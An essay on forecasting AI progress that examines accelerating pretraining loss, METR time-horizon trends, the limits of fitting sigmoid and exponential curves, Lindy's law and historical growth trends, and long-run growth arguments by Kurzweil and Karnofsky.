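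Improvement has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The speedup ranges from four to ten times depending on how METR fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report from the Swedish technology news site Techkoll. If compute grows steadily, a scaling law predicts the opposite, with loss falling slightly less each year.

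OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, so it doesn't refute the scaling law, which relates loss to compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI had stopped making its pretraining runs bigger for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how each GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, until GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. A run that continued the trend would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI credits the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and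 compute. Some of it is probably pretraining catching up after the lull.

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change after GPT-4 in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast with 2026. But it can't easily explain a steep fall in loss two years later. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the break is less clear because its loss had kept falling in the years before. The acceleration looks real, but the sevenfold figure may be due as much to OpenAI's slow progress in earlier years as to its fast progress in 2026.

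### Better models with the same loss

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's index shows a break in 2026. If loss determined capability, both should have jumped then too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He notes that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

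| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but had the third-highest score. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of what Grok 4 had taken a year earlier.

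Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, ECI scores still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). He isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, about half of recent progress came from something other than better text prediction.

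METR's researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. This fits an earlier result from Epoch AI, which found a speedup on every capability measure except WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools.

Reasoning at length also brings diminishing returns to compute. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, its charts showed accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for time spent thinking. These methods opened a second source of gains when further gains from pretraining had become expensive. Someone who had extrapolated only the pretraining curve in 2023 would have badly underestimated the models of 2026.

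### Problems where compute helps little

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even a galaxy of computers could solve only slightly larger ones. Suppose a machine has n switches, and the only way to find the right combination of settings is to try every one. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each added switch doubles the work. Since 10⁴⁰ is about 2¹³³, 40 more orders of magnitude of compute would allow only 133 more switches. A quantum computer needs about 2^(n/2) steps for this kind of search, and physicists have proved that it can't do better, so the same increase would allow 266 more switches.

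| Operations for a problem of size n | Example | Effect of 40 more OOMs of compute |
|---|---|---|
| n² | Comparing every pair of items | n grows 10²⁰-fold |
| n³ | Schoolbook multiplication of n-by-n grids | n grows 2 × 10¹³-fold |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every setting of n switches | n grows by 133 |
| n! | Trying every order of n stops on a route | n grows from 20 to 46 |

The last two rows assume exhaustive search, which a clever method can often avoid. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, more than the 10¹²⁰ bits that Krauss and Starkman thought any civilization could ever process, yet AI has been beating the best human players since 2016 while examining only a tiny fraction of those positions. Encryption is a risky example for the same reason. Trying all 10⁷⁷ keys of a 256-bit cipher would be hopeless, but a mathematical weakness can make it unnecessary. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that in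 early December 2026, US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new kinds of encryption, though the details were still unclear.

Mathematicians have proved that a few problems have no efficient solution. For example, if chess is extended to boards of any size, the computation needed for perfect play must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Very strong play might still take little computation.

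Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit. In these, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts with an error δ stays within a tolerable error Δ for a time

t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. Each extra decimal place of precision therefore adds the same amount of time. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. If we knew where the Earth is to within 15 meters, we would lose track of its place in its orbit after about 100 million years. Forty more decimal places would extend the forecast by 400 million years, less than a tenth of the Solar System's age. They would also mean measuring the Earth's position to a ten-thousandth of the Planck length, the scale at which current theories of space break down. More compute is no help with that.

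Other questions need an experiment that takes time, such as whether a drug prevents dementia over 20 years. A computer can suggest better drugs and perhaps find early signs that one is working. It could replace the trial only if it could simulate people accurately enough, and checking the simulation would also require trials. A million times as much compute might reduce the number of trials without making any of them much shorter.

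### Why mathematics has been different

Mathematics needs no experiments, and a program can check a formal proof quickly even if finding it took enormous effort. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, and major results then came one after another. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions a problem that AI helped settle after 87 years. According to Techkoll, OpenAI said in December that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which holds that any smooth four-dimensional space that is topologically a sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere.

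Exhaustive search could not have done this. If a proof has 100 steps and each offers ten plausible options, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes. If a model's judgment narrows the options to 1.5 per step on average, the number of routes falls to 4 × 10¹⁷. That is a reduction of 82 orders of magnitude, twice as many as the galaxy would add to our compute. With 1.2 options per step, about 80 million routes remain, and a present-day data center could try them all. A fairly small improvement in judgment can therefore make an impossible search manageable, and using compute to improve judgment can help far more than using the same compute to search.

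We don't know how much of the jump came from lower loss. As thezvi points out, everything about the models was improving at the same time, so the lower loss may have accompanied the jump without causing it. The solved problems also turned out to have proofs within reach, and some of the remaining ones may have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

### No unit for extreme capability

Whether capability grows in proportion to compute depends on how capability is measured. The table describes the same increase of 40 orders of magnitude in compute in several ways. It assumes roughly 12 ECI points per order of magnitude and uses Naam's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

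| Measure | Effect of 40 more OOMs of effective compute |
|---|---|
| Reducible error, α = 0.05 | 100 times smaller |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 490 points higher |
| Time horizon, now 27 hours | About 10²⁷ years |
| Switches in an exhaustive search | 133 more |

The same assumptions that give a modest-looking hundredfold improvement in the first row give a time horizon far longer than the age of the universe in the third, so the third row should not be read as a forecast.

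The index has no natural unit, so it can't settle whether capability grows in proportion to compute. If Epoch AI squared every score, the models would stay in the same order, but a straight line over time would become a curve. A gain of 490 points would be more than 24 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and no existing benchmark has questions hard enough to show what that would look like. Pachocki notes that models had largely mastered GPT-3's benchmarks by the time of GPT-4, and that testing GPT-2 on most modern ones would make little sense. Putting today's models and a galactic computer on the same scale would require a long chain of overlapping tests, and someone would have to write and grade the hardest of them.

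Time horizons have a meaningful unit, but nobody could work long enough to measure very long ones. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would reach a million years of full-time work in 2034, and our species is only about 300,000 years old. Large teams have done jobs of that size, since the Apollo program employed about 400,000 people at its peak, but dividing a job among many people is not the same as one person doing it for longer. METR also couldn't have several groups repeat a project like the Moon landing to get the geometric mean of their times.

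Capability has no unit of measurement, but a forecaster can avoid this problem by naming a specific achievement, such as proving a particular theorem or predicting rainfall a month ahead. Chaos theory gives some idea of how much extra compute could improve the rainfall forecast, but nobody knows how much compute is enough to prove the theorem until a model finds the proof.

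## Can the data show when an exponential will bend?

Exponential growth in AI has to slow at some point, since chips, money, energy and the speed of light all limit it. To estimate when, three researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons in early 2026. They concluded that the slowdown had already begun, but within months new models were far above their curve. A more careful fit might have done no better, because the early part of an S-curve holds almost no information about its ceiling.

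### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The logistic curve follows from a simple assumption about growth. If N is the growing quantity and K is its ceiling, then

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate at the start. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is exponential. The growth rate then falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling N has reached. It is 1% below r when N is 1% of the ceiling, and half of r at the inflection point.

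The table shows three logistic curves that start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 250 | 256 | 256 |
| 12 | 2,906 | 4,079 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 8,676 | 61,505 | 65,532 |
| 20 | 9,906 | 511,856 | 1,047,478 |

After eight years, the lowest curve is only 2.5% below the highest, although their ceilings differ 100,000-fold. Real measurements of AI are much less precise. METR says the error bars on its time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. At its inflection point, a logistic curve is half as high as the exponential it initially followed, so a single measurement with that much error can't show whether growth has passed the inflection point. Combining many measurements helps, but only once the slowdown has lasted for a while.

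Estimating the ceiling from a small slowdown is just as unreliable. If growth has fallen to 95% of its original rate, the formula puts the ceiling at 20 times the present level. If the true figure is 90%, the ceiling is ten times the present level, and if it is 100%, there is no sign of a ceiling. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of training compute, fourfold to sixfold a year, is proportionally more than twice as wide as the range from 90% to 100%.

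In its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR had only 12 frontier models to fit, so it used a two-parameter exponential. METR wrote that it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if" the trend will plateau.

Marketing researchers have known for decades that it is hard to tell from early data when growth will slow. They often forecast sales with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969, in which some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others imitate them, producing an S-curve. According to *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026), estimating that curve takes sales data that include the peak year of adoption, and by then much of what a forecaster wanted to predict has already happened.

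*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fits Bass's model to 33 quarters of household solar adoption and forecasts the next five. The forecasts missed by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the paper's best model, which represents the choices of individual households. The fitted coefficients imply that adoption would peak about 24 years after the start, nearly three times the length of the record.

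One remedy is to start with an assumption about the curve and revise it as sales figures arrive, as in *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026). But when there are few observations, the forecast depends mostly on the assumption. Knowing the ceiling from another source helps more. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies the logistic formula to power technologies and sets the ceiling, K, at total electricity consumption, which no technology can exceed. Nobody knows of a comparable maximum for a time horizon.

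### The Wharton forecast

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a single sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future.

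They also proposed an explanation. In their second model, a time horizon is the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a language model can do without special training in reasoning, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, with scales set by γ₁ and γ₂. In the fit, base capability reaches its inflection point on November 21, 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning reaches its own on June 6, 2026. On this account, base models were leveling off just as reasoning began to improve quickly, so the combination looked like a single exponential. Progress would then plateau without another breakthrough.

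Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between curve and data. The last column gives the square root of this error, assuming they measured horizons in minutes, as METR does.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Two technologies, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
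| Two technologies, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Two technologies, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison, which the single sigmoid seems to win easily, isn't fair. They chose the single sigmoid to minimize the error being compared, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and the two-technology curves were fitted to the results of individual attempts at tasks. Some of the curves also have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and all of them were tested only on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues add that nobody has verified that the two technologies multiply, and that data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

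Their own results illustrate how little the data could settle. The single sigmoid had its inflection point in June 2025, while under the two-technology model, reasoning would keep speeding up for another year. Yet the paper's abstract says the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", a stronger claim than the caveats allow. The full title of *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further and states flatly that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

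### Why raw and logarithmic fits disagree

Much of the disagreement with METR comes from how each side measured errors. Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of one minute for an early model whose actual horizon was two seconds, and 140 minutes for a recent model whose actual horizon was 160 minutes. The first prediction is wrong by a factor of 30 and the second by about an eighth. But in raw minutes, the first error is less than one minute and the second is 20, so squaring the errors makes the second count more than 400 times as much as the first. If a forecaster squares the differences between logarithms instead, the first counts about 650 times as much as the second.

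A fit to raw values depends almost entirely on the last few models. From late 2024 to late 2025, their values rose nearly in a straight line on a linear scale, as the middle of a sigmoid does. A logarithmic fit gives equal weight to each doubling since 2019, so it can miss a recent change of pace.

The logarithmic fit is the better choice for these data because METR's uncertainty is a factor of about two at every horizon, which amounts to a couple of seconds for the weakest models and hours for the strongest. Fitting the raw values gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest absolute errors. But the logarithmic fit still doesn't show when the exponential will bend, because an early sigmoid also looks like a straight line on a log scale.

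### What the next models did

OpenAI released o3 seven weeks before the Wharton inflection date and GPT-5 two months after that date. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of about 1.5 hours and GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2.25 hours. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so if the curve passed close to both horizons, its ceiling should be between 3 and 4.5 hours.

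In January 2026, two weeks before the paper, METR had already published a higher figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. This estimate alone couldn't refute the sigmoid, because much of the interval lay below the curve's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, with an estimate of about 12 hours.

That estimate was also uncertain. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. (Anthropic said it had not trained on them.) Fitting other reasonable curves to the relationship between task length and success lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR also suspected that its figures for the strongest models were too high, because when task lengths are measured with noise, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates.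 It thought the excess was perhaps 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

The move to a new set of tasks also complicates the comparison. It had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so the Wharton curve would level off at up to seven hours on the new scale. Only later results removed the doubt. By November the best public models had reached as much as 27 hours, outpacing even the exponential that Ge and colleagues considered too optimistic. Starting from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon of less than three hours, METR's original trend of doubling every seven months would have reached only about nine hours by then, or 14 with the same 55% adjustment.

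People who expected exponential growth were surprised as well. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given a little under 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted that the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least once, and four of them reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

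Her first forecast now looks more accurate than her revised one. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median and far below 100. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to harder tasks by then, and the old tasks might have given a higher figure. Still, an experienced forecaster with the latest data changed her estimate fourfold because of one model, and she may have moved it in the wrong direction.

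Cotra also described a way for the curve to bend upward. Managers can usually divide a project that takes months into smaller jobs, but an hour of debugging is much harder to divide. If agents could reliably do 80-hour jobs and divide larger projects among themselves, the horizon might rise sharply even if the underlying model didn't improve. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a big project well can itself take months.

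### Using a trend's age to guess how long it will last

The blogger Scott Alexander made the Wharton paper his leading example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential ends but objects to treating this as a reason to expect the end soon. AI has a ceiling, but we can't infer from this when AI will reach it, and it could be far above the level that worries people. He thinks anyone who predicts an early plateau should either model what drives AI progress or adopt a neutral default.

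The default he suggests is Lindy's law, by which a trend lasts about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case at least as much time remains as has passed. More generally, if a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

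T / (T + t)

By the same rule, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago has an 86% chance of erupting within the next hour, if we know nothing else about geysers. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so T is seven years. The chance that the trend continues for another two years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. The median time remaining is seven years. Alexander says the trend should last that long "on average", but the mean under this formula is infinite, because the chance of a very long life shrinks so slowly.

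That slow decline is a problem over long periods. The formula gives a trend that has lasted seven years a 7/97, or 7%, chance of lasting another 90. If AI's power use doubled every year for those 90 years, it would need the whole galaxy, but even light could not have reached most of the galaxy in that time. The rule therefore assigns a 7% chance to something impossible. This doesn't count against Alexander, who offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance, because here we know that nothing can travel faster than light.

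The starting date also matters, even for short forecasts. Alexander uses 2019, but his rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's trend appears to have steepened around 2024. Someone else might start in 2012, when the current boom in neural networks began.

| Trend counted from | Years so far | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts another 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 13% | 13% |
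| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 7% |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 2% |

The chance that the trend ends within two years varies fourfold depending on the starting date. "Ends" is also ambiguous, since the trend that people noticed in 2024 ended by speeding up. The rule is equally useful against confident forecasts of a plateau next year and of another 30 years of growth. If the trend began in 2019, the chance of 30 more years is less than one in five under this rule. Kaplan's rule was stricter. He treated the length of the record as the most that anyone could extrapolate, while Alexander treats it as the median estimate of how much longer the trend will last.

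### How older curves ended or continued

There are historical examples for both sides. Alexander gives examples of people who predicted a slowdown too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report from the International Energy Agency, predicted year after year that new solar installations would stop growing, and each time they grew again.

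Extrapolation has also failed for solar power. In 2015 the Oxford researchers Doyne Farmer and François Lafond noted that if the trend simply continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels generating 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar panels generated about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. The agency's figure now looks too low.

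US energy use closely followed an exponential until 1973, when its growth slowed abruptly. Until then it had grown by 3.2% a year, and an exponential explained 97.6% of the variation, according to Clean Energy Futures' *Facts About Energy*. METR's exponential fits about as well, at 98%. Between 1973 and 2002, after the oil crisis had raised prices, US energy use grew by only 0.9% a year. Extending the earlier curve would have overestimated the 2002 figure by about 90%. Growth had not slowed before 1973 to give any warning, and the country had not reached a physical limit.

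Six decades of steady growth in US oil production didn't guarantee that the pace would continue either. Production grew by about 9% a year from 1860 to 1920, according to the American Physical Society's *Pedagogical Energy Modeling*. Another 50 years at that pace would have multiplied it 74-fold, but it rose only about eightfold by 1970, when it peaked.

Even after US energy growth had slowed, the data didn't show what would come next. On Do the Math, Murphy fitted two logistic curves to the record from 1650 onward. In the first, energy use levels off at 4.4 terawatts. In the second, the total energy ever extracted levels off, as it would if a finite stock of fuel ran out, so yearly use peaks in 2009 and then falls toward zero. Both fitted recent data far better than an exponential did, and Murphy couldn't tell them apart. Repeating the fits on raw instead of logarithmic values lowered the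 growth rate of the best exponential from 3.0% to 1.8% a year, but barely changed the logistic curves, which had already passed their inflection points.

### Stacked sigmoids

Some long exponentials consist of successive S-curves, each from a new technology that takes over as the last one levels off. Alexander's example is the airspeed record. When propeller aircraft approached their limit, jets took over, and further generations of engine raised the record until it stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour in 1976. The record had risen by about 4% a year since 1945. Another 50 years at that rate would have taken it to 28,000 kilometers per hour, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Alexander attributes the halt to a lack of economic and political will to develop the next kind of engine, so even someone who understood jet engines perfectly could still have been wrong about when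 the record would stop rising.

Moore's law lasted longer because chipmakers found more ways to continue it, but it has slowed. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that transistor density would double every year, and in 1975 that it would double every two years, but doubling now takes more than three years, according to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022). Until about 2005, each generation of chips ran about 40% faster and gained another 41% from better design, which together doubled performance. When clock speeds stopped rising, manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that programmers can divide up.

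Zhang fits the slowdown with a curve that has no ceiling, in which the logarithm of transistor density grows in proportion to t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. The curve seems to bend too little. Its growth rate falls by 14% between 1975 and 2021, but Zhang reports that the doubling time lengthened by more than half. By this formula, density in 2943 would still be growing at 60% of its 1975 rate. Zhang sensibly uses it to forecast only another 20 years. The formula does show that a trend can bend without approaching a plateau, so even a clear slowdown wouldn't prove that a sigmoid was the right curve to fit.

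Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about stacks like these, in which each technology is a sigmoid, the sigmoids are multiplied together, and their inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially. After that, its growth rate falls by an equal step each time a technology levels off, reaching zero after the last. With four technologies, growth drops to three quarters of its original rate, then to half, then to a quarter, then to zero. To keep the original pace, someone has to introduce a new technology whenever an old one levels off.

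This makes the date of a bend even harder to predict, because it depends on inventions nobody has made yet. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curve can't show whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning, and that this is a question for people who know the field.

Doubling every year for 90 years multiplies a quantity by about 10²⁷. If each technology could deliver a hundredfold improvement before leveling off, that growth would take 14 technologies in succession. If each of the 13 successors had a 90% chance of arriving in time, the chance that all of them did would be about 25%. These numbers are illustrative, but a trend that is very likely to continue through the next change of technology can still be unlikely to last 90 years.

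### Error bands on a trend

Famous examples on either side prove little, because people remember the forecasts that went badly wrong. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested extrapolation systematically, using cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. From each possible past date, Farmer and Lafond extended the trend of the previous few years and compared the result with what had happened, making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years.

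They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change. The shocks never fade, so an unexpectedly good or bad year shifts the whole future path. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the line τ years ahead. The average squared error then grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the record, error in the estimated trend is the main source of forecast error. This gives Kaplan's rule of thumb some mathematical support.

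Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs, forecast errors for the 53 records grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts. The trends were therefore predictable enough for extrapolation to be useful, even though some of them broke. Beyond about 11 years, though, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The test may also make extrapolation look more reliable than it was, because Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies whose full records showed no significant improvement, and a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to leave out. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose costs rose.

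The forecast for solar panels used 33 yearly price changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and typical shocks of about 15%. It predicted that prices would probably keep falling, with a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The table applies the same formula to longer periods.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast (share of starting price) | 95% band around it |
|---|---|---|
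| 5 | 61% | 2.6 times higher or lower |
| 10 | 37% | 4.3 times |
| 20 | 14% | 10 times |
| 50 | 0.7% | 100 times |
| 100 | 0.005% | 3,800 times |

The last two rows go well beyond the 20 years of the main test. They also assume that solar panels keep improving by the same process for a century, with no minimum cost for materials, so the real uncertainty is larger.

AI trends have shorter records and faster growth, and both widen the forecast bands. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. If that relationship extends to something that doubles every year, and a forecaster has seven years of data, the middle forecast for ten years ahead is about 1,000 times today's level, with a 95% band from slightly below today's level to 1.2 million times today's level. For 90 years ahead, the middle forecast is 10²⁷ times today's level, with a band from about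 10⁵ to 10⁴⁹ times.

The formula comes from work on costs and is only approximate for such a short record. AI's growth has also been steadier so far than these shocks imply. But even with shocks half as large, each end of the 90-year band would be about 11 orders of magnitude from the middle, or a factor of about 100 billion. The galaxy has 100 billion stars, so a forecaster couldn't tell from the trend alone whether AI would need the output of one star or of the whole galaxy.

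## How do forecasters treat claims of growth over centuries and millennia?

The error band on a 90-year AI trend includes both the scale of a single star and that of a whole galaxy, so anyone forecasting centuries ahead needs more than the trend. Some forecasters add a theory of why growth continues, some add a much longer historical record, and others start from physical limits. Their conclusions range from a universe full of intelligence within 300 years to an economy that stops growing.

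### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Intelligent Universe*, Ray Kurzweil (2002) expects new technologies to sustain the exponential growth of computing. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to do so. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors were already in use in radios and could take over. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to succeed integrated circuits in the same way. He argues that growth speeds up because people use each technology to build the next. By his figures, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every three years in the early 20th century, every two years in the middle of the century, and in less than one year by 2002.

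Ray Kurzweil applies what he calls the law of accelerating returns to technology in general. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He extends the same reasoning into space.

| Event | Kurzweil's date |
|---|---|
| Computers on the scale of the solar system | Around the end of this century |
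| Computing reaches the solar system's limit of 10⁷⁰ to 10⁸⁰ calculations per second | Early in the 22nd century |
| A civilization reaches Type II | One century, or at most two, after reaching our level of radio technology |
| Intelligence saturates the universe | Within 300 years of 2002, if the speed of light is not a limit |

The last date assumes that computing capacity grows a thousandfold every decade. Over thirty decades it would increase by a factor of 10⁹⁰, which matches Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the universe.

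Kurzweil expects tiny self-replicating machines to carry intelligence outward at close to the speed of light. He discusses wormholes and possible changes in the speed of light as ways to go faster, but calls them speculative. In the 2002 talk, he says the 300-year date rests on a conjecture. He also argues that a civilization trillions of times more intelligent than ours will find a shortcut if one exists. That may be true, but intelligence doesn't affect whether one exists.

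Astronomers have seen no signs of other civilizations, which is a problem for this theory. If our galaxy had thousands of civilizations with radio, and every one reached Type II within two centuries, astronomers should have seen signs of some. Kurzweil concludes that humanity is probably the most advanced civilization around. The lack of signs would also fit Haqq-Misra and Baum's suggestion that such rapid growth is unsustainable, and Kurzweil gives no independent evidence against that.

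Other critics object to the law itself. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses him of choosing technologies that fit and ignoring the many that don't. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess examines Kurzweil's statement that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven. Bess argues that this soon becomes absurd if taken literally. If the time kept halving, all the remaining progress would fit into 28 years, and technology would become infinitely advanced in 2028. Under Kurzweil's less extreme rule, that the pace doubles every decade, the third stretch takes about four and a half years instead of three and a half, and progress stays finite at every date.

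The physicist Theodore Modis supplied some of Kurzweil's evidence. He merged 15 lists of turning points, from the origin of life to modern inventions, into 28 milestones, and Kurzweil presents the shrinking gaps between them as proof of continual acceleration. Modis instead argued, in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and other papers, that growth in nature follows S-curves and that what looks exponential is the early part of one. His curve for the same milestones showed the rate of change peaking around the end of the 20th century, implying that the gaps would soon start to lengthen.

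Modis is right that exponentials level off, but his date for the inflection point is much less secure. He placed it at the very end of the record, as the Wharton forecast did with METR's time horizons, and his data were 28 events that people had picked for their importance.

### More than one economy per atom

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, starts from ordinary economic growth. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy grows 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in rich countries. After 8,200 years it would be

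1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He counts every atom in the galaxy, although even light could reach only a small part of it in that time. Leaving out the unreachable atoms would bring the date forward by only a few centuries.

Karnofsky adapted the argument from the economist Robin Hanson. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's version, which assumes that the economy doubles every 15 years and so would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. At that rate, there would be the equivalent of one present-day economy per atom in about 3,500 years.

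From this Karnofsky concludes that growth cannot continue at a few percent a year forever. It could stagnate, falling gradually toward zero. It could explode, with the economy doubling every year or every month. He thinks yearly doubling would hit a limit within 250 years, and monthly doubling within 20. Or a catastrophe could cause a collapse from which civilization never recovers. He considers stagnation less likely than an explosion, because growth has sped up over thousands of years.

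Some readers answered that a problem 8,000 years away can wait. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, replies that the long view shows how unusual the present is. Growth at today's rate has lasted a couple of centuries and can last at most about 80 more, a small part of the time our species has existed. That's a fair answer, but counting atoms can't show which century the change will come in. The economy could grow 2% a year for another thousand years, to 400 million times its current size, without running out of atoms. Karnofsky's case for a change this century depends on the history of acceleration and on what AI might do.

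### Can value grow without matter or energy?

Economists raise the stronger objection to energy limits, that value can grow without using more material, as when a better medicine replaces an old one. Murphy considered this in 2011, in the sequel to his calculation of when humanity would need a galaxy's energy. Resilience reprinted the sequel as *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011). Since 1950 the world economy had grown by about 5% a year, faster than energy use. Some of the difference came from efficiency, which Murphy thought was improving by about 1% a year and could perhaps double before reaching its limits. The rest came from activities that need little energy, such as finance and other services.

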